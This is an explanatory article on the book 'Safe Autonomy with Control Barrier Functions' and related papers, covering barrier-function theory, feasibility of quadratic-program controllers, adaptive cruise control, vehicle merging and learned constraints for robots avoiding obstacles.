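# Safe Autonomy with Control Barrier Functions, by Wei Xiao, Christos Cassandras and Calin Belta

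## The book and the theory of control barrier functions

*Safe Autonomy with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), by Wei Xiao, Christos Cassandras and Calin Belta, is a book about keeping self-driving cars, mobile robots and drones within safety limits set by their designers. Its main tool is the control barrier function (CBF), a function of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe. The controller limits how fast the function's value may fall, and tightens that limit as the value nears zero, so that it never becomes negative. The method belongs to control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering physical systems.

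Springer published the book in May 2023 in its Synthesis Lectures on Computer Science series. It has 212 pages and ten chapters. Xiao earned his PhD at Boston University and was a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when the book came out. By 2026 he had joined the robotics engineering department at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026). Cassandras heads Boston University's Division of Systems Engineering and specialises in systems that combine continuous motion with sudden events. Belta, then a professor of mechanical engineering and director of the robotics laboratory at Boston University, derives controllers that provably meet a specification. The university's *Two books published from Hybrid & Networked Systems Group* (2023) announced the book alongside one by Max Cohen and Belta on learning-based control, and recommended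 the CBF method for "real-time systems that require high-frequency reactive control".

This outline is based mostly on Springer's chapter abstracts. After an introduction to autonomy and safety, chapter 2, *Control Barrier Functions*, traces CBFs back to classical optimisation and applies them to optimal control. Chapter 3, *High Order Control Barrier Functions*, extends them to machines whose controls affect safety only indirectly. The next two chapters address the risk that the safety condition requires more than the brakes or motors can deliver. Chapter 4, *Feasibility Guarantees for CBF-Based Optimal Control*, uses analysis, and chapter 5, *Feasibility for CBF-Based Optimal Control Using Machine Learning*, uses data. Chapter 6, *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, covers noise and changing control limits, and chapter 7 covers systems with unknown dynamics. Chapter 8, *Hierarchical Optimal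 Control with Barrier Functions*, presents a method that plans an efficient trajectory and then tracks it safely. Chapter 9 applies the theory to traffic networks, and chapter 10, *Applications to Robotics*, applies it to ground robots, autonomous driving and an aerial vehicle.

Booksellers may list different contents for the book. Schweitzer's list, which does give the subjects of chapters 1, 7 and 9, has nine chapters. It leaves out chapters 5 and 8 and adds one called "Conclusions and Future Directions", which doesn't fit Springer's numbering because the robotics chapter is the last of ten. Chapter 5, on machine learning, certainly exists, since Springer has a page for it that lists it as pages 53 to 72.

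The derivations below come from the authors' papers on the same methods and from an independent overview of the field. The robot heading toward a wall and its numbers are an illustration.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The theory covers control-affine systems, which engineers write as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading, and x' is its rate of change. The control u is the list of numbers the controller can set, such as a motor force or a steering rate. The function f gives the motion when the control is zero, and g describes how the control changes that motion. "Affine" means that at any one state x' depends on u only to the first power, so doubling u doubles its effect. This restriction is useful later because it makes the safety condition linear in u.

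The designer writes the safety requirement as b(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state. The states that satisfy it form the safe set. For a robot that drives straight at a wall, b can be the distance from its bumper to the wall. Safety means that the safe set is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts there stays there at all later times.

Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a set is invariant if and only if b is not falling at any point on its boundary, where b = 0, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues recount in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The proof requires b to have a non-zero gradient on the boundary. This condition is awkward for choosing a control because it doesn't restrict the robot's motion until the bumper touches the wall. Some later definitions required b' ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which is too restrictive because the robot could never move closer to the wall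 than it already is.

The CBF condition sits between the two:

b' + α(b) ≥ 0.

The function α is a class K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and zero at zero. This lets b fall quickly far from the edge, where α(b) is large, but prevents it from falling at the edge, where α(b) is zero, as Nagumo's condition requires.

Suppose the robot commands its own speed u towards the wall, so that b' = −u, and take α(b) = 0.5b. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.5b. Four metres from the wall the robot may drive at 2 metres per second, one metre away at 0.5, and at the wall it must stand still. To see that b can never become negative, write k for 0.5 and multiply the condition b' + kb ≥ 0 by the positive number e^(kt). The left side, e^(kt)(b' + kb), is then exactly the derivative of e^(kt)b. Since that derivative is never negative, e^(kt)b never decreases, and therefore

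b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−kt) ≥ 0.

A robot that starts four metres away and always drives at the limit is about 1.5 metres from the wall after two seconds and under 3 centimetres from it after ten, but never reaches it. A larger k would let it drive faster and brake later, with the same guarantee.

For a curved α, we can compare b with the solution y of y' = −α(y) that starts from the same value. Zero is also a solution of that equation, and two solutions cannot cross if α is Lipschitz continuous (its steepness stays below some bound). So y never falls below zero, and b never falls below y. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao and Belta, 2022) states this result as a lemma, and the rest of the theory depends heavily on it.

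For a system with a control, the chain rule splits b' into two parts, and the condition reads

L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where L_f b is the rate at which b changes through the drift f, and L_g b is the effect of the control on that rate. A function b earns the name of CBF only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one permitted control satisfies this inequality. Xiao and Belta call b a "candidate" until someone has fixed an α for which that holds. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the inequality at all times then keeps the system in the safe set.

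*Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) remarks that a common version of the invariance result holds only for the interior of the safe set, although the literature widely states it for the whole set. The result can fail at boundary points where the gradient of b is zero. For example, if b(x) = −x², the only safe point is x = 0. A system with x' = 1 satisfies the condition there, because b and b' are both zero, but it leaves the point immediately. Ames and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-zero gradient on the boundary. The problem does not arise when b is the distance to a wall.

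Outside the safe set, where b is negative, the condition has meaning only if α is an extended class K function, which, unlike a plain class K function, is defined for negative numbers. In that case α(b) is negative and the condition forces b to rise. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors may push a real machine out of the safe set, and the same controller then drives it back.

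### One quadratic program per time step

A robot could stay safe by never moving, so the controller also needs a goal. A control Lyapunov function (CLF), V(x), measures how far the system is from that goal, and is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the controller keeps V' ≤ −cV for some positive constant c, V shrinks exponentially and the system converges to the goal.

Xiao and Belta combine the two functions in a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. At each time step the computer takes the current state x as fixed and looks for the control u and a number δ that minimise

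|u|² + pδ²

subject to three constraints:

- L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0, for safety;
- L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)u + cV(x) ≤ δ, for progress to the goal;
- u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, for the limits of the motors and brakes.

The machine applies the resulting u until the next step, when the computer solves a new QP from the new state. Ames and colleagues describe a variant that leaves the goal to an existing controller k(x) and minimises |u − k(x)|². The QP then works as a filter that passes the existing controller's command through when it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one.

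The safety constraint is hard, so the program may not violate it. The goal constraint is soft because the slack δ lets the program miss the required rate of progress, with a penalty weighted by p. Suppose a mapping error puts the robot's goal one metre behind the wall, and take V = (b + 1)² and c = 1. When the robot reaches the wall, the goal constraint without slack requires a speed of at least 0.5 metres per second, while the safety constraint requires a speed of zero or less. If both were hard, the QP would have no solution and the robot would have no command. With the slack, the program sets u = 0 and δ = 1, and the robot stays where it is. Xiao and Belta acknowledge that nothing then guarantees the robot will reach its goal. However, according to a note to the abstract of chapter 4, the slack ensures that the goal constraint can never make the QP unsolvable. The QP can become unsolvable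 only if the safety constraint conflicts with the control limits.

The resulting trajectory is also suboptimal, because the original problem is to minimise the total effort, the integral of |u|² from start to finish, while each QP minimises the effort at a single instant. A driver who sees a red light far ahead lifts off the accelerator early, but a QP has no term for what will happen in ten seconds, so the safety constraint has no effect until it binds. Model predictive control, the main established alternative, optimises over a stretch of future time. Xiao and Belta concede that this makes it more likely to find a feasible solution, but the optimisation is then generally nonlinear and much harder to solve. The book addresses the QPs' lack of lookahead with the two-step procedure in chapter 8.

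A smaller gap between the theorem and the computer is that the theorem requires the CBF condition at every moment, whereas the QP imposes it only at the start of each step. If the wall-bound robot at four metres computes its limit of 2 metres per second and holds that speed for one second, it is two metres from the wall when it recalculates. If it holds the speed for three seconds, it hits the wall. Short steps keep the error small. Separate research covers controllers that hold their output between updates, and *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites some of it.

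### When the control acts on acceleration

Real vehicles do not command their speed. They command a force, and so an acceleration. Let v be the robot's speed towards the wall and let the control u now be its acceleration, so that b' = −v and v' = u. The CBF condition becomes

−v + α(b) ≥ 0,

and u has disappeared from it. The inequality is either true or false at the current state, and no choice of control at that instant can alter which. A QP cannot use it.

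The relative degree of b is the number of times one must differentiate it along the dynamics before the control appears. It was one for the robot whose control was its speed, and it is two here, since b'' = −u. A plain CBF works only for relative degree one. The same difficulty arises in the book's running case study, adaptive cruise control (ACC), which is the task of holding a desired speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. It also arises for almost any position requirement on a machine that pushes, brakes or steers.

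Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solved it with the high order control barrier function (HOCBF). For a requirement of relative degree m they build a chain of functions:

ψ₀ = b,

ψᵢ = ψᵢ₋₁' + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, m,

where each αᵢ is a class K function. Every link applies the CBF recipe to the one before it. Each also contains one more derivative of b, so the control first appears in the last, ψₘ, and the QP enforces ψₘ ≥ 0 in place of the plain CBF condition. With linear αᵢ the chain reduces to an earlier construction by Nguyen and Sreenath, the exponential CBF.

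If ψ₀, …, ψₘ₋₁ are all non-negative at the start, we can prove that this keeps b non-negative by applying the lemma m times, working backwards.

1. The controller keeps ψₘ ≥ 0. By definition this means ψₘ₋₁' + αₘ(ψₘ₋₁) ≥ 0, which is the lemma's condition applied to ψₘ₋₁. Since ψₘ₋₁ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative.
2. But ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0 means ψₘ₋₂' + αₘ₋₁(ψₘ₋₂) ≥ 0, the same condition one link down. Since ψₘ₋₂ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative too.
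3. The argument repeats down the chain until it reaches ψ₀, which is b.

If α₁ and α₂ are the identity for the accelerating robot, then ψ₁ = b − v and ψ₂ = b − 2v − u, so the constraint ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes u ≤ b − 2v. When the robot is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At the same distance and 3 metres per second, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more.

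The theorem guarantees forward invariance for the set of states where ψ₀, …, ψₘ₋₁ are all non-negative. This set is the intersection of m sets and is smaller than the original safe set. The robot stays safe if it starts with b ≥ 0 and v ≤ b. A robot four metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second satisfies the first condition but not the second, so the theorem does not guarantee its safety. The designer can often fix this by choosing a different α₁. With α₁(b) = 2b, the second condition becomes v ≤ 2b, which the same robot satisfies. Xiao and Belta note that a suitable choice always exists except in extreme cases, such as a robot that is already touching the wall and still moving towards it.

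Another complication arises when a machine's controls first appear in different derivatives of b. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs*, Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues (2022) consider a wheeled robot that is controlled by a driving force and a turning acceleration and must keep a minimum distance from a point. The force appears in the second derivative and the turning acceleration only in the third. If the designer stops at the second derivative, the robot can avoid the obstacle by braking but not by steering. The third derivative contains both controls, but also the rate of change of the force, which the controller does not set. The paper's integral HOCBF therefore treats the force as part of the state and its rate of change as a new control. The QP chooses that rate and the turning acceleration, and the computer integrates the rate to obtain the force.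 The limits on the force become safety requirements with their own barrier functions. According to its abstract, chapter 3 of the book ends with this method and a simulated example.

### What the theorem assumes

The invariance theorem applies to a machine only to the extent that the machine follows the equation x' = f(x) + g(x)u. Suppose the robot that commands its own speed stands on a slight slope that adds 0.1 metres per second towards the wall, and the model leaves the slope out. If the robot starts four metres away and drives at its computed limit, it touches the wall after about six seconds, even though the CBF condition appears to be satisfied throughout. In *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021) name accurate dynamics as one of the main challenges of the approach, and chapter 7 covers this challenge.

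The controller also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If a sensor overstates the distance to the wall by ten centimetres, the same collision occurs, because the robot has less room than the controller calculates. The theorem doesn't provide a way to obtain b for a real scene, so someone has to turn "do not hit the pedestrian" into a differentiable function of quantities that the machine can measure.

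The system must start in a safe state, which for an HOCBF means a state inside every set of the intersection. Chen and colleagues observed in 2026 that most existing CBF formulations for connected and automated vehicles still assume this. Xiao and Belta also assume that solutions of the equation exist for all future time. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) warns that proofs based on Nagumo's theorem need that assumption too.

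Finally, a control that satisfies the condition must exist at every moment, and the controller must apply it. Such a control may not exist for the robot four metres from the wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second. With α₁(b) = 2b and α₂ the identity, the robot starts inside the intersection, but the constraint requires it to brake at 7 metres per second squared or more. If its brakes can manage only 5, the QP has no solution, even though steady braking at a little over 3 would stop the robot in time.

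## Following and merging cars with limited brakes

In adaptive cruise control (ACC), the book's running case study, the safety constraint can require more braking than the car can deliver. The equations and simulations again come from the authors' papers.

### How a solvable problem becomes infeasible

Let b be the gap to the car ahead minus the minimum distance. The lead car drives at a constant speed v_p, the follower drives at speed v, and the control u is the follower's acceleration. Then b' = v_p − v, which is negative while the follower is closing in, and b'' = −u. The control first appears in the second derivative, so the problem needs an HOCBF. With two linear class K functions of equal slope p, the chain is

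ψ₁ = b' + p·b,

ψ₂ = ψ₁' + p·ψ₁ = −u + 2p·b' + p²·b,

and the requirement ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ 2p·b' + p²·b.

Xiao and Belta obtain the same inequality with an extra term for friction and air resistance, which help the follower to slow down.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from none of the papers. A follower is closing in at 10 metres per second, aims to keep its speed, and can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. With p = 1, the constraint at that closing speed is u ≤ b − 20, so the follower can hold its speed until b falls to 20 metres. The QP then applies the gentlest braking the constraint allows, which after t seconds is 10t·e^(−t) metres per second squared. This would peak at 3.7, but it passes 3 after about half a second, and the QP then has no solution. At that point the car could still keep the minimum distance, because full braking would use only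 13.9 of the 15.3 metres it has left.

With p = 0.4, the same follower starts to brake at 50 metres and never needs more than about 1.5 metres per second squared. For a closing speed w, braking starts at b = 2w/p and peaks at pw/e, where e is about 2.718, so any p up to about 0.8 keeps the braking within the limit here. The drawback of p = 0.4 is that the follower starts braking 33 metres earlier than it would if it waited until full braking was necessary, at b = 17 metres. A small p also shrinks the set of starting states that the HOCBF theorem covers. At this closing speed, b must be at least 25 metres at the start for p = 0.4, compared with 10 metres for p = 1.

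### Penalties and a speed cap

According to the abstract of chapter 4, Xiao and colleagues first deal with this conflict by assigning weights, which they call penalties, to the class K functions. In the example above, the penalty is p. For a curved function such as b², a small multiplier weakens the function near the edge of the safe set but leaves the car a lot of freedom when the gap is large.

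Xiao and Belta tested penalties on a simulated car of 1,650 kilograms. It started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a lead car travelling at 13.89. The minimum distance was 10 metres, and the controller solved a new QP every tenth of a second. The car stayed within its braking limit of 0.4 g, or 3.9 metres per second squared, with linear functions at p = 1 and with quadratic functions at p = 0.02. This is consistent with the illustration, where p = 1 required peak braking of 3.7, above 3 but below 3.9. After 20 seconds the car with linear functions was within half a millimetre of the minimum distance, while the car with quadratic functions still had 13 metres more than the minimum. A linear function followed by a square root, again with p = 1, restricted the car from the start and kept it from ever reaching its desired speed.

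Penalties give no guarantee, because the designer has to find a small enough p for each car, road and closing speed. In this simulation, Xiao and Belta left the braking limit out of the QP and relied on p to keep the braking demand low enough.

Chapter 4 then adds another CBF to keep the QP solvable. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) gives the details. The argument below assumes equal slopes p and a braking limit a, and leaves out friction.

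1. The safety constraint is compatible with the brakes as long as 2p·b' + p²·b ≥ −a. Write b_F for the margin, 2p·b' + p²·b + a. The QP stays solvable if b_F never becomes negative.
2. The control appears in the first derivative of b_F, so b_F can serve as an ordinary CBF. But its constraint could conflict with the others in turn, and a new CBF for that conflict could bring another, without end.
3. To stop the regress, give b_F a linear class K function of slope 2p. Its constraint then works out as u ≤ (2p·b' + p²·b) + (p/2)·b' + a.
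4. The bracket is the limit that the safety constraint already imposes. If the remainder, (p/2)·b' + a, is not negative, any control that satisfies the safety constraint satisfies this one too.

The remainder is non-negative when v ≤ v_p + 2a/p, so ensuring feasibility for ACC reduces to capping the speed. The cap cannot cause a new conflict with the brakes, because it and the safety constraint both set only upper limits on acceleration, and braking harder satisfies both.

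In the illustration, the condition caps the closing speed at 6 metres per second when p = 1, which the follower exceeds, and at 15 when p = 0.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the QP to stay solvable. With p = 0.8, a closing speed of 10 exceeds the cap of 7.5, but braking would peak at 2.9 metres per second squared and the QP would stay solvable.

The paper's simulated car started at 6 metres per second and had a desired speed of 24, with the same lead car and the same brakes. With slopes of 1 and 2, the speed cap was 19.8 metres per second. Without the cap, the QP became infeasible after the car exceeded that speed. With it, every QP had a solution, but the car could not reach its desired speed. Slopes of 0.5 and 1 raised the cap to 25.7, so it no longer kept the car from reaching 24. Xiao and colleagues also tried an older approach that adds the minimum braking distance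 to the required gap, and report that its constraint conflicted with the braking limit. The cause is unclear, because full braking behind a lead car at constant speed should always satisfy that constraint in continuous time.

The guarantee holds for ACC if the car starts below the cap and in a state where the safety constraint and the brakes are compatible. The paper doesn't guarantee that a suitable remainder exists for other machines. It also assumes that the braking limit is known, which isn't true of a real car on a wet road.

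### Weakening brakes and noise

In chapter 6, "Adaptive Control Barrier Functions", Xiao and colleagues address that problem with two kinds of adaptive CBF. According to the abstract, penalties work well when the control bounds are fixed and there is no noise, and the adaptive versions are for cases with changing bounds or noise. The journal article of the same title gives the technical details.

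A parameter-adaptive CBF turns the penalty into a variable p₁(t), and the QP sets its rate of change, ν. This adds a term b·ν to the ACC constraint, which loosens the constraint when b and ν are positive. Since ν has no upper limit, while b is positive a large enough ν lets the car satisfy the constraint with whatever braking it has available. A CBF keeps p₁ from becoming negative, and a CLF drives it towards a small target value so that the car starts braking early. In the simulations, p₁ had to be small before the safety constraint took effect but often had to grow afterwards.

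A relaxation-adaptive CBF replaces b with b − r(t), where r is an adjustable, nonnegative buffer. The controller keeps b ≥ r ≥ 0, so the original requirement still holds. For ACC, Xiao and colleagues recommend a target buffer of at least the minimum braking distance. This version adds fewer variables to the QP for safety requirements of high relative degree, but it makes the car react earlier than necessary.

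Both versions keep b non-negative as long as the QP has a solution and the model is exact. The article proves a theorem about whether a solution exists for the parameter-adaptive version, provided the constraint takes effect before the last moment at which the original problem is still solvable. The designer has to choose the target for p₁ so that this happens. Even then, the proof shows only that a workable control law exists from that moment on, and a QP that optimises a single instant might not produce it.

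The simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, slipping tyres steadily lowered the braking limit from 0.37 g to 0.2 g after the safety constraint had taken effect. The QP with a fixed HOCBF became infeasible, while both adaptive versions always had a solution and took less than 0.01 seconds per step. With a constant limit of 0.23 g, the parameter-adaptive car braked at full force almost all the way to the minimum distance, and any weaker brakes would have let it come too close.

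The article's runs at that same limit also included random errors of up to 2 metres per second in the speed and 0.45 metres per second squared in the acceleration. With these errors, the car with the fixed HOCBF came too close, and the adaptive car did not. Both adaptive versions also kept their distance when the errors were twice as large. These are only sample runs, though, and to guarantee safety under noise, the designer has to know a bound on the noise and build it into the constraint.

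### Tuning, and a second attempt at a guarantee

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), two of whom helped invent the adaptive method, object in *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* that it needs "extensive and non-trivial hyperparameter tuning". This is because p₁(t)·b need not increase with b when p₁ is also changing, so it is not a proper class K function of b. The designer therefore has to add an upper bound on p₁ and a CLF that keeps p₁ near a small value, and it isn't obvious how to set either one. The number of such additions grows with the relative degree.

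Their replacement multiplies b itself by a variable a(t) that always stays positive. The product a·b is non-negative exactly when b is, so the safety requirement does not change. With a linear class K function of slope k, the first link in the chain becomes

a·(b' + (k + a'/a)·b) ≥ 0.

The term a'/a adjusts the slope while the car drives, and the designer only has to keep a > 0. Liu and colleagues call the result an auxiliary-variable adaptive CBF.

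The new method's developers compared it with the parameter-adaptive CBF on the usual ACC problem, with an initial speed of 20 metres per second and a braking limit of 0.23 g. Both methods kept the distance. The new method braked more smoothly near the end, and changing one number in its cost function made the car brake earlier on slippery roads. Because its developers also tuned the parameter-adaptive CBF, the comparison is modest evidence that the new method is better, but it clearly needs fewer constraints, as the equations show.

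The new method also needs tuning. In one run with large slopes and weak brakes, the QP became infeasible after 25.3 seconds, and Liu and colleagues had to adjust the cost function by hand to make the car brake sooner. They also acknowledge that the method does not always guarantee safety and feasibility together. *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) automates the adjustment. Its algorithm simulates the car until a safety and feasibility criterion fails, goes back a fixed number of steps, and changes the number in the cost function by gradient ascent until the criterion holds over those steps.

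Meanwhile the same three researchers had returned to using a separate feasibility constraint. In *Feasibility-Guaranteed Safety-Critical Control with Applications to Heterogeneous Platoons*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023) write that neither the adaptive nor the auxiliary-variable CBFs can guarantee a solution, because they only soften constraints or enlarge the set of feasible states. This contradicts the stronger claims for adaptive CBFs in the earlier article. The new paper extends the method behind the speed cap to general control-affine systems and assumes that the original problem is solvable.

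Its test used three cars in a line. The first car's acceleration swung between −2 and 2 metres per second squared once a second, and the second and third cars had braking limits of 0.4 g and 0.35 g. Without the feasibility constraint, the QPs for these two cars began to fail after 16.7 seconds. Adding the constraint made both cars brake earlier and reach lower top speeds, and their QPs always had a solution.

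If a car waits until the QP becomes infeasible before braking as hard as possible, it may be too late to keep the minimum distance. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of emergency braking with limits of 0.2 g and 0.25 g. The cars that relied on it fell below the minimum distance, one starting at 18.7 seconds and the other at 22.9 seconds, while the cars with the feasibility constraint stayed far enough back.

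### Merging

Where two roads merge, a car must also leave room for cars on the other road. In *Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event/Self-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, Sabouni, Cassandras and colleagues study this problem for automated vehicles that share information inside a control zone before the merging point. The vehicles may cross the merging point, for example, in the order they entered the zone.

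Each car must stay at least 1.8v + δ behind the car directly ahead, where 1.8 seconds is a customary reaction time and δ is a fixed minimum distance. At 20 metres per second this means 36 metres plus δ. Because the required gap depends on speed, the control appears in the first derivative of b, and a plain CBF is enough:

u ≤ (v_p − v + k·b)/1.8.

The safety constraint can still conflict with the brake limit. A car that enters the zone at exactly the minimum safe gap, closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, would have to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared.

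A car must also keep the same gap behind the car that merges just before it from the other road, but only at the moment of merging. A CBF has to be a smooth function that applies throughout the approach, so the researchers replace the 1.8 seconds with a function of the car's position that reaches 1.8 at the merging point. The requirement then tightens gradually as the car approaches.

Safety constraints alone would not make the traffic efficient, so each car uses the two-step procedure of chapter 8. Ignoring all other traffic, it first computes a reference trajectory that minimises a weighted sum of travel time and energy use, measured by the integral of u²/2. A formula gives this trajectory almost instantly, with acceleration that falls linearly to zero at the merging point. At each time step, a QP then finds the control that follows the reference as closely as the CBF constraints allow.

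Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car enters the zone at 20 metres per second, 400 metres before the merging point. For one choice of weights, its reference starts at an acceleration of 0.94 metres per second squared and reaches the merging point after 16 seconds at 27.5 metres per second, compared with 20 seconds at constant speed. If a car from the other road crossed one second earlier at the same speed, the gap would be 27.5 metres, but the rule requires 49.5 metres plus δ. The CBF constraint then makes the following car fall behind its reference and cross later.

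Sabouni and colleagues also address the time steps. If a step is too long, a car can drift within it into a state where the next QP has no solution. In their event-triggered scheme, the computer solves a new QP when a car's state reaches a set bound. In their self-triggered scheme, it predicts when a constraint would next fail and solves a new QP by then. Both schemes greatly reduced the number of infeasible QPs and the need for communication in simulation, but neither addresses conflicts between the constraints within a single QP. The feasibility constraint is again an option for those conflicts, and Liu and colleagues report that it has worked in merging control.

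### Traffic rules that conflict

An obstacle, like weak brakes, can leave a car unable to satisfy every constraint. If a van is parked across most of a lane, a driver may have to choose between crossing the lane marking, passing too close to the van and not moving. A human driver usually crosses the line when the road is clear, but a controller that treats every traffic rule as a hard constraint cannot.

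*Rule-Based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a separate paper that Xiao, Belta and colleagues wrote with the driverless-car company Motional, gives the controller a way to choose which rules to relax. The designer sorts the rules into classes and ranks the classes by priority. The controller first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule, using CBFs to enforce the rules and a CLF to drive the car to its destination. If it finds none, it relaxes the rules step by step according to their priority, so a rule about lane markings can be relaxed before one about pedestrians. The same procedure can also be used to evaluate a completed drive, which fails if the controller can find a trajectory whose violations are less serious under the ranking.

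## Learning from data when obstacles or dynamics are unknown

In chapter 5, Xiao and colleagues use machine learning to keep the QP solvable. According to the chapter's abstract, one method learns the parameters of an HOCBF, and the other learns an extra constraint for the QP. The designer still writes the safety requirement b(x) ≥ 0 by hand.

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras explain the same two methods in a tutorial, *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*. It cites a 2025 journal article, so it is considerably newer than the book. Parameter learning goes back to *Feasibility-guided learning for constrained optimal control problems* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020), and the learned constraint to *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2023). The details below come from the tutorial.

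### Obstacles of known shape in unknown places

The main example is a wheeled robot that has to reach a destination among obstacles. The designer knows their shapes but not their locations. The robot detects an obstacle only when it comes within about 7 metres of a sensor with a 120-degree field of view. The robot's state consists of its position, heading θ and speed v, and its controls are a turning rate u₁ and an acceleration u₂:

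x' = v cos θ, y' = v sin θ, θ' = u₁, v' = u₂.

The vehicle can drive at up to 2 metres per second, turn at up to 0.2 radians per second, and speed up or brake at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At top speed its tightest turn has a radius of 10 metres, so it has to start steering early to get around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. To be safe, it must stay at least 7 metres from the obstacle's centre. This requirement has relative degree two, so it needs an HOCBF.

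Xiao and colleagues call an unsafe set regular if the feasibility of the QPs does not depend on the system's starting state, and irregular otherwise. A circle, for example, is regular because the robot needs the same control effort to get around it from any direction. A rectangle is irregular for a robot that cannot move sideways, since some paths lead past a corner and require a sharp turn. Two overlapping circles are also irregular, because the robot can drive into the notch between them and get stuck.

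Taken literally, the definition of a regular set excludes even the circle, because 6.65% of the states sampled around a circular obstacle in the tutorial's tests led to an unsolvable QP. In practice, it makes more sense to call a set regular if one choice of HOCBF parameters works from most ordinary starting states.

### Learning how late to react

For this robot, the HOCBF uses the class K functions p₁·b^q₁ and p₂·ψ₁^q₂. Parameter learning looks for values of p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ that suit one type of obstacle.

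The aim is to maximise what Xiao and colleagues call feasibility robustness. They measure it by the value of b at the moment when the HOCBF constraint first restricts the robot. A lower value is better, because the robot can then move freely for longer. This is useful when obstacles are unknown, since a constraint that should take effect 10 metres from an obstacle comes too late if the sensor sees only 7 metres ahead. But as in adaptive cruise control, a robot that reacts too late may need more braking or steering than it has. The method therefore looks for the latest reaction that still keeps every QP solvable:

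1. Draw random values for the four parameters and simulate a whole drive past an obstacle with each set. Label the set feasible if every QP had a solution, and infeasible otherwise.
2. Train a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, on equal numbers of feasible and infeasible sets. This produces a function H(p, q) that is positive where the classifier predicts a feasible drive.
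3. Start from a feasible set and change the parameters in small steps that delay the constraint's activation. H serves as a CBF in this search, so the parameters approach the predicted infeasible region only slowly, like a robot approaching a wall.
4. If a step leads to an infeasible drive anyway, because the classifier was wrong, try a step that ignores H. Stop when the result no longer improves.

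The tutorial compares the guided search with ordinary gradient descent, which is the same search without H, and the classifier seems to add little here. With 4,000 training samples, the classifier was right 97.0% of the time, and the guided search found a better result than gradient descent in 26.6% of tests and a worse one in 24.0%. If these are shares of the 1,000 test samples, the difference is only 26 cases, which could easily be chance. The gap was wider with 3,000 training samples, at 28.2% better and 21.8% worse, but with 500 the guided search did worse than gradient descent. Both methods found a best activation distance of 4.6 metres, compared with 5.0 metres for the best random sample.

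The tutorial's formula requires powers of at least 1, but the learned value of q₂ is 0.70, which gives a function that is not Lipschitz continuous at zero. Xiao and colleagues allow such values because they expect the robot to stay far enough from the obstacles to avoid that point.

With these parameters, the simulated robot avoided randomly placed circles of different sizes and reached its destination, unless the obstacles formed a trap. The controller needed less than 0.01 seconds per step, while two standard path planners, A* and RRT, took 1.3 and 0.3 seconds. The planners had a full map and tended to find shorter paths. They also needed no training, which can take several hours for the CBF method.

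### Learning which states to avoid

Sampling learning leaves the HOCBF unchanged and learns a constraint that keeps the robot out of states where the QP has no solution. The speed cap in the car-following example served the same purpose, but Xiao and colleagues derived it by algebra, which is rarely possible for more complicated machines.

The computer places one obstacle, samples states around it and solves the QP from each. For a regular obstacle, it checks feasibility one time step ahead. For an irregular one, it simulates 60 steps, or six seconds, so that a state also counts as infeasible if it leads into a trap later. A support vector machine then learns a function H(z) that is positive for feasible states, where z contains the robot's heading, its speed and its position relative to the obstacle. Because the position is relative, the same H works for every obstacle of that shape, wherever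 the sensor detects it. The QP enforces H(z) ≥ 0 through another HOCBF.

This new constraint could also conflict with the control limits, so the researchers retrain. They add H to the QP, sample new states and learn a new boundary, so that any conflict caused by the old H shows up as an infeasible sample. The table gives the share of sampled states where the QP is infeasible.

| Learned constraint in the QP | One circle | Two overlapping circles |
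|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65% | 8.11% |
| After one round of training | 5.28% | 1.09% |
| After two rounds | 0.58% | 0.21% |
| After three rounds | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Xiao and colleagues also state a theorem that the problem stays feasible at all later times if the system starts where H(z) ≥ 0 and the controller always satisfies the new constraint. The theorem assumes that the classifier classifies every state correctly. The final classifiers did so for 96.0% of the test states with the single circle and 92.5% with the overlapping circles, so the theorem doesn't cover either experiment. It also doesn't guarantee that a control satisfying the new constraint always exists.

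A classification error is harmless if H is negative at a feasible state, because the robot only takes a longer route. The infeasibility rate is a better measure of the danger, and 0.04% corresponds to about 10 of 25,000 sampled states for the single circle and 40 of 100,000 for the pair. This rate is not the probability that a whole drive fails, because a drive passes through many states, most of them far from any obstacle. None of the 20,000 states sampled 13 to 32 metres from the single circle, outside the training area, was infeasible.

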